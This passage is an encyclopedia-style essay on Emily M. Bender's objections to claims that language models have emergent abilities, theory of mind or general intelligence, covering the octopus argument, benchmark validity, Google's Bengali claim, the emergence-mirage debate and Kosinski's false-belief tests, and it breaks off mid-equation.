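# Emily M. Bender on claims that language models show emergent abilities, theory of mind and professional competence

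## What Bender asks of a claim about a language model

Emily M. Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, with a background in syntax and in writing grammars as software. She is best known for the phrase "stochastic parrots", which she and her co-authors introduced in a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue a sequence of words. Its developers usually train it further to answer requests. Since 2020 Bender has argued that neither fluent output nor high test scores show that an LLM understands anything.

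In 2023 Bender publicly rejected three claims about LLMs: that they acquire abilities nobody trained them for, that they have theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want), and that passing medical and bar exams shows professional competence. Her objections draw on an older argument about language and another about tests.

### Form and meaning

The argument about language grew out of a quarrel on Twitter. Bender told Quanta Magazine (2025) that people kept insisting to her that LLMs "really do understand". She said the computational linguist Alexander Koller proposed a peer-reviewed paper to settle the matter, but that the paper did not settle it.

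Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, bytes, or movements of the mouth or hands. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write it as a set of pairs, M ⊆ E × I, where each pair (e, i) joins an expression e to a communicative intent i, which is what a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding means recovering i from e. A listener first works out what the words conventionally mean, then uses the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind to infer the intent. The paper uses "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings. Such a system's training data contains many expressions but no intents, and Bender and Koller argue that no learner can reconstruct the pairs from expressions alone.

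In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O is hyper-intelligent and very good at statistical patterns, but it has never seen the islands or anything on them. After listening long enough, it can predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and replies in B's place.

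Small talk goes well because it only has to be coherent. Next, A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks about B's experiences with it. O has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that, and A is satisfied. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for a way to make a weapon, but O can't help. Bender and Koller conclude that O never learned meaning, and that its earlier replies made sense only because A actively interpreted them.

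The first claim in this story is that O lacks meaning, which follows from the definition if O really has no access to intents. The second is that O will therefore fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and got back "You're not going to get away with this!" The second claim looks weaker now, because a current chatbot will produce a workable catapult design and sensible advice about bears.

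Current chatbots are an awkward test of the argument because developers also train them on images, people's ratings of answers and the results of running code. Bender and Koller exempted such cases, writing that a system could conceivably learn meaning from training data that ties form to something else, to the extent that the data represents that meaning. Their 2020 argument therefore cannot establish what a modern chatbot lacks, and a chatbot's success does not refute it. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on text in 2020, is the harder case for them. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that he gave it logic questions to expose a memorised party trick, but had to admit to his research group that it was "much more" than that.

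In a 2023 post Bender put a human in the octopus's place. She asks readers to imagine being in the National Library of Thailand, unable to speak Thai or read its script, with access to every book except those containing pictures or other languages. Given time, you could learn which strings are common and which occur together, but you still wouldn't know which one means "river". You could look for a translation of a novel you know well, but that would rely on knowledge from outside the text, which a model trained only on text doesn't have. Bjarnason (2023), in *Thought experiment in the National Library of Thailand*, quotes her conclusion that such a model has only "knowledge of distribution of linguistic form".

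### What a test measures

Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure in the population taking it. For most patients, an eye chart measures eyesight. But a patient who memorized the chart in the waiting room can get the bottom row right despite poor eyesight, so for that patient the chart measures memory.

The memorised chart also has a direct counterpart in machine learning called data contamination, in which test items, or close variants of them, appear in a model's training data and can inflate its score. Even without contamination, a test can fail to measure in a model what it measures in a person, because the model may draw on something different to answer a question that is entirely new to it.

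*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to benchmarks, the fixed sets of test items used to score and compare models. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms include "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall", and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

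One of Raji and colleagues' examples is GLUE, a set of English-language tasks from 2018 offered as an evaluation of general language understanding. Its creators informally surveyed colleagues, collected 30 proposals and discarded many for practical reasons such as licensing and awkward formats. By Raji and colleagues' count, two of the remaining tasks concerned single sentences, two concerned similarity and paraphrase, and four concerned inference. None covered pragmatics, the study of how context shapes what people mean. The tasks also mixed knowledge of English with knowledge of the world, so a score could not separate the two. One of the creators of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects, but 45% of its images came from the United States and 1% from China. People then read too much into benchmark results. In January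 2021, for example, Microsoft announced that its model had passed human performance on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, and called this a milestone "toward general AI".

Much of this is criticism of careless sampling, and careful sampling would answer it. Raji and colleagues also argue that no dataset can measure general ability, even if it is expanded. That is harder to accept as it stands, because every examination is finite and examiners still draw conclusions that go beyond its questions. If this claim can be defended, it is because nobody has said what a test of "general" ability should sample from. Bender had been more favourable to broad benchmarks a year earlier, when she and Koller called efforts like SuperGLUE "a good step" towards testing models across tasks. Raji and colleagues still wanted benchmarks, but narrow ones for well-specified jobs, with error analysis and purpose-built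 test suites for broader questions.

Bender later used the paper against an article by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig, who argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had already arrived and cited the range of tasks that models perform. In the podcast episode *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Bender and Hanna (2023) went through the list. Bender said that answering questions, summarising and explaining were all the same task, continuing a string, and that people merely interpreted the results differently. A defender of the article could accept this, since "general" roughly means that one mechanism serves many purposes. They would still have to settle how well it serves them.

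### The "Sparks" paper and the 2025 debate

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 154-page report on early experiments with GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They described its performance in mathematics, coding, law, medicine and other fields, and concluded that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as an early, incomplete version of an AGI system.

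Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna discussed the paper two weeks later in *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023), an episode of the same podcast, which they host together. Bender called the paper "failed science that fails because there's no construct validity". She said Bubeck's team had used tests as evidence of intelligence without soundly defining intelligence or showing why a test designed for people would reveal it in an LLM. She also traced the paper's definition to a 1994 statement signed by 52 psychologists, and found that the signatories affirmed differences in average IQ between racial groups. She considered that racist, and a sign of the views that accompany the idea of a single scale of intelligence.

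Bender said openly that she had not read the whole paper, because large parts of it were GPT-4 output and she had no intention of spending time on those. This doesn't weaken her complaint about the definition, which appears at the start of the paper. Separately, she did not explain why the 1994 statement's other contents would make its wording unsuitable as a working definition. Her complaint that the tests had no rationale required more reading than she did. Bubeck's team explained that GPT-4 might have seen any published benchmark, so they invented new tasks and probed its answers. They conceded that this method was informal and subjective. It reduces the risk that GPT-4 had already seen the tasks in training, but does much less to show that success means the same thing in GPT-4 as in a person.

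Bubeck, by then at OpenAI, defended the approach when he and Bender debated on 25 March 2025. According to *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), an account of the evening by its host, the Computer History Museum, he agreed that benchmarks do not show understanding and said that one can judge it only by interacting with a system and probing how deep it goes. This is a better reply than a list of scores would have been. In an oral exam, a candidate who has memorised the answers may answer the first question but will struggle with the third follow-up, which the examiner made up on the spot. Bubeck also pointed to the pace of change, from high-school mathematics to problems that no human can solve alone.

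Research on the internal workings of text-trained models adds to his case. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, with no rules and no picture of a board. They could then read the position of the discs from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to flip a disc, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. The network was trained on form alone, yet it built a working model of the game that produced the form. If text reflects the world in a similar way, a good enough predictor of text may have to reconstruct some of the world. In that case, the octopus would not need to memorise an endless list of replies, contrary to what Bender and Koller supposed.

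Bender and Koller had answered an early version of this objection in 2020. They accepted that internal representations capture some aspects of meaning, such as which words are similar, but called this a "weak reflection" of actual meaning. The representations have no interpretation in the world and would not be enough to build a coconut catapult. They also considered programs that learn to translate from separate text in two languages, with no translated examples. If such programs matched the accuracy of ordinary translation systems, Bender and Koller wrote, that would seem either to contradict their conclusion or to mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. But if any success can be taken to show that the task never required understanding, no behaviour can count against their thesis.

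At the debate Bender instead argued that the claim that LLMs understand is extraordinary, and that the data needed to verify it must not be hidden. A system's replies may look like reasoning, but without the training data an observer is only testing how closely the system models that data. This is her best answer to Bubeck's comparison with an oral exam, because an examiner knows roughly what the candidate has read, while an outsider questioning GPT-4 did not know what it had been trained on. Li's team avoided the problem by controlling all of their network's training data. But an Othello board is far simpler than the world, and the moves determine it completely, so the experiment shows that a network can learn some structure from form alone and leaves open how much.

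### The review of 445 benchmarks

In 2021, Bender's case against benchmarks rested on a few prominent examples. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined benchmarks on a larger scale, using a definition of a benchmark adapted from Raji and colleagues. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences. A keyword search left 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. A team of 29 experts then sorted these by hand, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and coded each for how its authors defined, sampled and scored the ability being tested.

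| Weakness | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No definition of the ability under test | 21.8% |
| A contested definition | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| Items drawn only from readily accessible datasets | 12.3% |
| No complete real-world task | more than 90% |
| No comparison with a human baseline | 67.6% |
| No evidence offered for construct validity | 46.6% |
| No statistical test or estimate of uncertainty | 84.0% |

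Nearly every article had at least one weakness. Bean and colleagues think contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. They support this with the example of GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths problems. Models scored significantly lower on new problems of the same kind written by other researchers, probably because the original problems were in the models' training data.

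The figures have two weaknesses. Reviewers coding the same article agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, including many of the tests used to support the boldest claims.

This strongly supports Bender's complaint about practice, but not the thesis that benchmarks cannot measure general ability at all. Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for better benchmarks, including representative sampling and held-out items, and they call GSM8K "generally valid" for grade-school maths despite the contamination. Poor validity can also hide an ability. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a strict format, which can lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. A bad test therefore supports neither a claim of understanding nor a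 denial of it.

### Her position in 2026

Bender (2026) is no less critical in *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia-style article from January. She writes that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She separates three things that researchers call generalisation: a system works on data that was not used to develop it, one type of algorithm suits many kinds of training data, or a machine learns as flexibly as people do. The first two are ordinary engineering, but she considers the third far more problematic and again cites ImageNet and SuperGLUE as sources of unsupported claims about it.

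In her February lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) restated the octopus argument and illustrated it with a conversation about an umbrella. Someone wonders aloud whether to take one and asks if it is raining. The other person says yes, and then denies having recommended the umbrella. The two of them have to work out how much the "yes" committed the speaker to, and the text does not contain the answer. Her slides describe language models as systems whose "only input is form", with GPT-3 as the example. That description fits GPT-3 better than it fits the chatbots most people now use.

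Bender's conclusions about what to do have grown more sweeping. In August Bender (2026) promoted a newsletter on leaving the "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" for firm resistance to AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, calls the parrot "an increasingly contested analogy", and Bender and her co-author Margaret Mitchell each published updates on it this year.

The February lecture also listed questions for anyone who encounters a claim about such a system. What is the task, and what are its input and output? Does the input contain enough information to produce an accurate output? Where did the training data come from, and how did the developers validate the system? One can put these questions to a company or a newspaper without accepting Bender's theory of meaning.

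## Emergent abilities and Google's Bengali claim

On 16 April 2023 the CBS programme "60 Minutes" broadcast a report on Google's work in AI. Scott Pelley, the correspondent, said that some AI systems "are teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". According to the transcript in CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, his example was a Google program that adapted on its own after someone prompted it in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, said that after very little prompting in Bengali "it can now translate all of Bengali", and that Google was now trying to reach a thousand languages.

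Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, never mentioned Bengali on air, though Fox News later attributed the claim about untrained skills to him. He said that people in the field call such systems a "black box" because they can't quite tell why a system gave a particular answer. Pelley asked why Google had turned loose on society a system it did not fully understand. Pichai replied that he didn't think we fully understand the human mind either.

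A CBS spokesperson told The Daily Beast that the program was PaLM, a language model Google announced in 2022. Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, pointed to Google's own paper on PaLM. BuzzFeed News reported that the paper listed Bengali as 0.026% of the training data, so Pelley's statement was wrong. Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which means about 200 million were Bengali, enough to fill hundreds of novels.

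Bender also criticized Manyika's sentence. She asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how Google had tested it, and complained that Manyika had ignored or hidden the Bengali text in the training data. She wrote in a blog post that if you "create ignorance about the training data", the system's performance will of course be surprising. Bjarnason singled out that line in *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes*.

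She also called Pichai's comparison with the human mind a "rhetorical sleight of hand". Pelley had asked why a company would release a system it doesn't understand, and the comparison doesn't answer that because companies don't release humans. AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023) quotes her complaint that the comparison invites viewers to imagine a chatbot as a person whose behaviour they have to live with. She told BuzzFeed News that talk of mysterious emergent properties makes regulation harder and helps companies shift accountability onto their systems.

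This last objection would hold even if PaLM had learned Bengali from nothing. Pichai was right that nobody fully understands how large neural networks arrive at their answers, and that is a reason to test them more. Regulators approve some drugs whose mechanism nobody understands, but only after trials of their effects.

Google spokesperson Jason Post told BuzzFeed News that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. He said Google had trained it to complete sentences in many languages, but not to translate between them or answer questions, and that PaLM "learned these emergent capabilities on its own". This claim differs from Pelley's, and the presence of Bengali in the training data is not enough to refute it, because a model could be trained on text in two languages without seeing translations between them.

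### Translations in PaLM's training data

Pichai had made a stronger version of Google's claim in 2022, when he demonstrated PaLM and said it "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", meaning sentences paired with their translations. A month after the broadcast, a study by one researcher from the University of Maryland and two from Google showed that this was very probably false.

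Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, used software to label the language of each word in PaLM's training data and pick out passages that mixed English with any of 44 other languages. They split those passages into sentences and used a separate model to match sentences that meant the same thing. About 0.34% of all passages contained at least one translated pair. They found more than 30 million pairs in total, including 6.6 million for French and 43,046 for Bengali. Two of the Bengali pairs included the label "Bengali:", which is how researchers usually ask a model for a translation. The matching software makes mistakes, and Briakou and colleagues expected more of them in less common languages, but nearly all 43,046 matches would have to be wrong for Pichai's statement to be true.

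Post's wording is still accurate about what Google intended, since nobody there set out to teach PaLM to translate. But when a web page gives an English sentence followed by its Bengali version, training a model to continue the page also trains it to translate.

To find out how much this practice mattered, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM with and without the translated text, which made up 0.5% of the training examples. In the versions without it, they substituted other text that mixed languages. The table gives the models' BLEU scores for translating into English after five worked examples. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

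| Model size and source languages | All training text | Translated text removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters: French, German, Spanish, Italian | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 1 billion parameters: 29 less common languages | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 8 billion parameters: French, German, Spanish, Italian | 30.4 | 27.4 |
| 8 billion parameters: 29 less common languages | 6.6 | 5.0 |

The smaller model, which had fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), owed much of its ability to translate from French and its neighbours to half a percent of the data. The larger model depended on that data much less. For Bengali alone, the larger model's score fell from 5.8 to 2.8, but both scores are too low for useful translation.

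Briakou and colleagues did not retrain PaLM itself, which has 540 billion parameters, so their experiment cannot settle how it learned to translate Bengali. If the effect keeps shrinking with size, PaLM may have learned much of this ability from separate Bengali and English texts, which would make Google's claim more interesting than its critics allowed. It would also matter for the octopus argument, because Bender and Koller had treated translation learned this way as a possible problem for their conclusion.

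The same study partly answers Bender's question about testing. It used 1,012 sentences from English Wikipedia, which professional test-makers had translated into every language in the study. With no worked examples, PaLM scored 30.8 from Bengali into English, compared with 44.9 from French. In the other direction, the standard prompt produced Bengali only about two-thirds of the time. When the researchers wrote the languages' names in their own scripts, that rose to 99.5%. So PaLM could translate a fair amount of Bengali, and its performance depended heavily on the prompt. A thousand encyclopedia sentences contain little slang, dialect or poetry, and these results do not show that PaLM could translate "all of Bengali".

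### What people mean by "emergent"

Pelley used "emergent" for a skill absent from the training data, while Post used it for a skill that Google had not explicitly trained. Michal Kosinski had made the same kind of claim as Post earlier that year, when he said that theory of mind had emerged in language models. Many machine-learning researchers instead use the word for a skill that appears abruptly as models grow. Showing this requires comparing models of several sizes, and "60 Minutes" showed viewers only one model.

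Bender tweeted that "emergent properties" "seems to be the respectable way of saying AGI". That is a fair reading of one passage in the interview, where Pichai described a view that algorithms show emergent properties "to be creative, to reason, to plan". But it doesn't fit Google's statement about translation, which named particular skills, or the research on abrupt change.

### Abrupt change and how to score it

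*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition, under which an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On a graph of performance against model size, the line stays near chance and then climbs steeply at some threshold. Extending the line from the smaller models would not have predicted the climb.

For example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems that included three-digit addition until they reached 13 billion parameters. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's design might be the reason, but PaLM later beat chance with much the same design and far more computation.

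In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score answers. If an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right independently with probability p, the chance of a completely correct answer is p¹⁰.

| Chance that each token is right | Tokens right out of ten, on average | Chance that all ten are right |
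|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

When a model's per-token accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.9, its score on a test that credits only perfect answers rises from almost nothing to a third. The next small improvement, to 0.99, raises that score to 90%. This calculation is approximate because tokens in a real answer are not independent, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that it roughly matched the published curves.

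"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored, using four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The models improved gradually with size when scored by the number of wrong tokens instead of by whole answers. A larger set of test questions showed that the small models, which had seemed to score zero, got a few answers right, too few for a short test to detect. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice.

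Wei and colleagues had foreseen part of this objection. They agreed that exact-match scoring can hide steady progress, but pointed out that jumps also occur on classification tasks, where a model doesn't have to get a long answer exactly right. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that on multiple-choice tasks, a model gets no credit until it gives the right option the highest probability, even if that probability has been rising all along. When they scored LaMDA, another family of Google models, on the probabilities instead, the jumps disappeared on the multiple-choice tasks they examined.

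Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the mirage paper had not fully dispelled emergence. Someone who needs a correct sum has no use for nine correct digits out of ten, so for that person the jump is real even if the model's accuracy on each digit improves gradually. Some jumps also appear with scores that give partial credit. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by their size. On some tasks, even with such scores, performance stayed at the level of guessing until prediction error fell below a threshold, and then it rose. The mirage argument therefore explains many of the published jumps, probably most, but not all of them.

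Schaeffer and colleagues' argument has little in common with Bender's, although people sometimes cite it in support of hers because both are sceptical about the word "emergent". Schaeffer and colleagues accept that larger models are better at arithmetic and dispute only the shape of the curve. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that bigger models do perform better, but that there was no evidence "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". Bender asks what the training data contained and whether the test measured the ability in question. A smooth curve would not settle either question, because models could improve gradually or suddenly whether or not they understand arithmetic.

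### The unit distance conjecture

The training data turned out to explain much of the model's Bengali, but it explains much less of what AI has since done in mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought this number could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, but the model showed that it grows faster than that in some arrangements. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

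The problem was open, so the training data cannot have contained this disproof. This rules out the simplest form of data contamination, in which a model memorises the answer.

The model needed the definitions, techniques and earlier theorems in its training data. But mathematicians also learn from books, and nobody concludes that those books already contained the theorems they go on to prove. The training data doesn't explain how the model found a combination that people had missed for eighty years.

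Bender's demand that companies be open about their training data still applies here to some extent. An outsider can check a proof without knowing what the model was trained on, but knowing which earlier work the training data included would help in judging how original the proof is.

In other respects the mathematical claim is the opposite of Manyika's. The conjecture has an exact statement, and other mathematicians could check the proof step by step. The octopus needed a generous listener to make sense of its replies, whereas someone checking a proof is looking for mistakes.

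A defender of Bender could answer that proof is a special case. One can in principle check a proof by formal rules alone, without knowing what a point or a distance is. Perhaps a model can find a proof the same way, and mathematics is where we should expect form to be enough. This reply is consistent with Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, but it makes the definition much less useful for predicting what models can do. In 2020, Bender and Koller expected the octopus's lack of meaning to show when it faced a new problem. If a system without meaning can overturn a conjecture that had stood for eighty years, we can no longer use its lack of meaning to predict which new problems it will fail to solve.

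## Theory of mind and Kosinski's tests

Michal Kosinski, a computational psychologist at Stanford's business school, based his claim on false-belief tasks, which psychologists use to test whether a child can keep track of what someone else believes. In one of Kosinski's versions, a bag is full of popcorn but labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label. The question is what she thinks is in the bag, and the right answer is chocolate. A child who answers "popcorn" has reported what they know is in the bag instead of what Sam believes.

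In the other common kind of task, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. A child who can follow John's beliefs will say John will look for the cat in the basket.

### The preprint of February 2023

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, reported that the newest version of GPT-3 performed about as well as a nine-year-old on theory of mind tasks. The classic stories were probably in the models' training data, so research assistants who did not know his hypothesis wrote 20 new tasks of each kind.

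Kosinski gave a model the story followed by an unfinished sentence, and looked at the first word it added. One sentence was about what was really in the bag, and another was about what Sam believed. A third tested her belief indirectly, by having her say what she loves eating, because the word "believes" might hint that the belief was wrong. He also ran every story with the popcorn and chocolate swapped. A model had to get all six answers right to solve a task.

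The November 2022 model, text-davinci-003, solved 17 of the 20 bag tasks and all 20 cat tasks, or 93% overall. To check that it wasn't just responding to which words appeared most often, Kosinski shuffled the words of one story of each kind 10,000 times. The model gave the right set of answers 3% of the time for the bag story and 11% for the cat story. Guessing between the two words for each answer would have given 12.5%.

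Kosinski concluded that an ability like theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of learning language. Alternatively, he wrote, language might contain unknown patterns that let a model solve the tasks without theory of mind. In that case, psychologists would have to ask whether children use those patterns too.

### Bender's response

Bender responded on 17 February 2023, thirteen days after Kosinski posted the paper. On the podcast episode *Call the AI Quack Doctor* (Hanna and Bender, 2023), she said she had not read the paper and did not intend to give him that much of her attention. She relied on a ZDNet article, from which she read out a score of "94 percent, or 17 of 20", although 17 of 20 is 85%.

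Bender said that experiments with ChatGPT were "completely unreproducible" because outsiders don't know when OpenAI changes it. This was a reasonable complaint about the ChatGPT website, but Kosinski had used a named model, set its randomness to the minimum and published his tasks and code. His abstract made it easy to confuse the two by calling the model "ChatGPT/davinci-003".

Bender also took "bespoke" to mean that nobody used the test on real people and that Kosinski had made it up, though she added "I guess". The stories were new, but psychologists had used the format since the 1980s. Writing new stories was also the right precaution against data contamination, a problem Bender raised in the same episode when discussing medical cases given to ChatGPT. According to Gilson (2023), in *Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans*, the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis suggested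 that GPT might have memorised the answers from articles about such tests. A model is unlikely to have memorised the exact answers to new stories, but it could still have learned the usual plot.

Her complaint about publicity was better founded. Hanna pointed out that no journal had published the paper, and Bender agreed. By then the press had covered it, and Kirk Borne had tweeted its title to 380,000 followers. He deleted the tweet when Bender objected, but she thought the damage was done.

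Finally, she objected that researchers had taken a test developed to measure something about people and given it to a language model merely because its questions and answers were text. This is her usual point about construct validity, and it still stands once one has read the paper. Kosinski had raised the same problem when he asked what the tests measure in children.

### What peer review did to the scores

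PNAS published the revised study, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, in the autumn of 2024. Reviewers had asked for changes to the stories, and Kosinski had added to each task three control stories in which the character's belief is true. In the controls for the popcorn task, Sam looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin phones to tell her what the bag contains. A model that always repeats the label gets the original story right but fails the controls in which Sam looks inside or gets the call. With the swapped versions, each task had eight stories and 16 questions, and a model had to answer all 16 correctly to pass.

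| Model | First version, February 2023 | Revised study, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci-002 (January 2022) | 70%, like seven-year-olds | 5% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 (November 2022) | 93%, like nine-year-olds | 20%, below three-year-olds |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) | not yet released | 20%, below three-year-olds |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | not yet released | 75%, like six-year-olds |

After the changes, the model behind the original headlines performed below the level of three-year-olds. Better stories alone cut its score to 60%, and the controls lowered it further. GPT-4 did much better. It had scored 95% before the changes, and in the revised study it solved 90% of the bag tasks and 60% of the cat tasks.

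The ages are only a rough guide. Kosinski took the children's averages for the revised study from an analysis of 178 earlier studies, and his scoring was stricter than what those studies typically used. He required 16 correct answers for credit on one task, which a six-year-old would not usually have to give.

Bender was right to distrust the score, though most of her stated reasons had little to do with why it fell. It fell because the first version of the tests could not distinguish a model that tracked Sam's beliefs from one that had learned to predict that a character would be mistaken.

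### Ullman's transparent bag

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, had found this weakness within weeks of the preprint. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), he gave davinci-003 the popcorn story again but made the bag of transparent plastic. Sam could now see the popcorn, so the label shouldn't have fooled her. The model still answered, with a probability of 95%, that she believed the bag was full of chocolate. It gave the same answer when Sam could not read, and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In the cat story, it wrote that Mark thought the cat was in the basket, although he had just moved it to the box.

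The model did sometimes answer correctly. In the transparent-bag test, it gave "popcorn" when Ullman used the indirect sentence about what Sam loves eating. He had first reported the opposite result, and traced the difference to an extra space in his original text. If a stray space can change the answer, the model was not tracking Sam's beliefs reliably.

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than an average score. Suppose a machine answers a hundred problems like 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. The failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers, so its 99% score doesn't show that it has almost learned to multiply.

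Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few failures cannot show how often a model fails or prove that it lacks an ability. He added that the model might simply not understand transparency. He was right about the failure rate, but his own controls, which included a version in which Sam opened the bag, confirmed Ullman's diagnosis of davinci-003. GPT-4's result is harder to dismiss on those grounds.

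Ullman had expected better models, and argued that even then one could accept the tests for children and doubt them for machines. He wrote that we judge minds partly by what produces the behaviour, which is why nobody feels rude ignoring a recorded message that wishes them a nice day. This answers Kosinski's dilemma about children, but it leaves open what kind of process would justify crediting a machine with theory of mind.

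### People fail the altered stories too

Ullman assumed that his changes would not trouble anyone with theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, which compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2 with 1,907 people across several experiments. On ordinary false-belief stories, both the people and the models scored almost perfectly. On altered stories like Ullman's, the GPT models did badly, but the 757 people who took this part also failed on half of the alterations.

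Strachan and colleagues could not tell whether people and models had followed the familiar script or had overlooked physical details such as transparency. Either way, the result weakens the argument that a model lacks theory of mind if it fails an altered test, since we don't conclude that about a person who misreads a story about a glass box.

The same study shows why researchers need to examine the answers behind a score. In one story, Jill has just bought new curtains, and Lisa tells her that they are horrible. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 often replied that the story did not say, which lowered its score because the expected answer was no. When the researchers instead asked which was more likely, GPT-4 chose correctly every time. LLaMA2 beat the human participants on the original question, apparently because it was biased towards assuming ignorance. In new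 stories, it failed to distinguish speakers who probably knew the relevant fact from those about whom the story gave no clue.

### Harder stories and strategy games

Later tests have required more than one step of reasoning about minds. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) used new handwritten questions about nested beliefs, such as what I think you believe she knows. GPT-4 matched adults overall and beat them at the sixth level of nesting. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about the limits of current models. Few people need six levels in daily life, and a program that can keep track of a long sentence may do better at that level for reasons that have little to do with social skill.

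Games avoid some of the problems with story-based tests, because a player has to act on a guess about another player to earn points. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that anticipated how the employee would respond to its past behaviour. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 human players. Without extra prompting, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 earned less.

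The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three opponents that reasoned to different depths. The researchers renamed the moves J, Q and Z because models respond to the usual names in habitual ways. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to the opponent and outperformed the human participants. This is better evidence than more bag stories would be, since memorising a plot doesn't help against an opponent that adapts.

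In the first game, the researchers also told some models to predict the employer's choice before making their own. This raised Gemini's average payoff from 14.2 to 22.4 points, although its predictions were less accurate than chance. Across the groups, players who switched choices more often tended to earn more, so Gemini may have improved partly by becoming less repetitive rather than by understanding its opponent. GPT-4.1's predictions were more accurate than chance, which makes the explanation in terms of beliefs more plausible for that model.

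### The case against human tests

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) give a more exact version of Bender's objection. They write that if a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm showed zero, you would not conclude that the robot is dead. Psychologists fit each test to a particular population, and its scores have their usual meaning only within that population. A trait that makes sense for people, who have bodies and social lives, may also be the wrong one to look for in a model.

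They put the problem in terms of a standard equation for a test question:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

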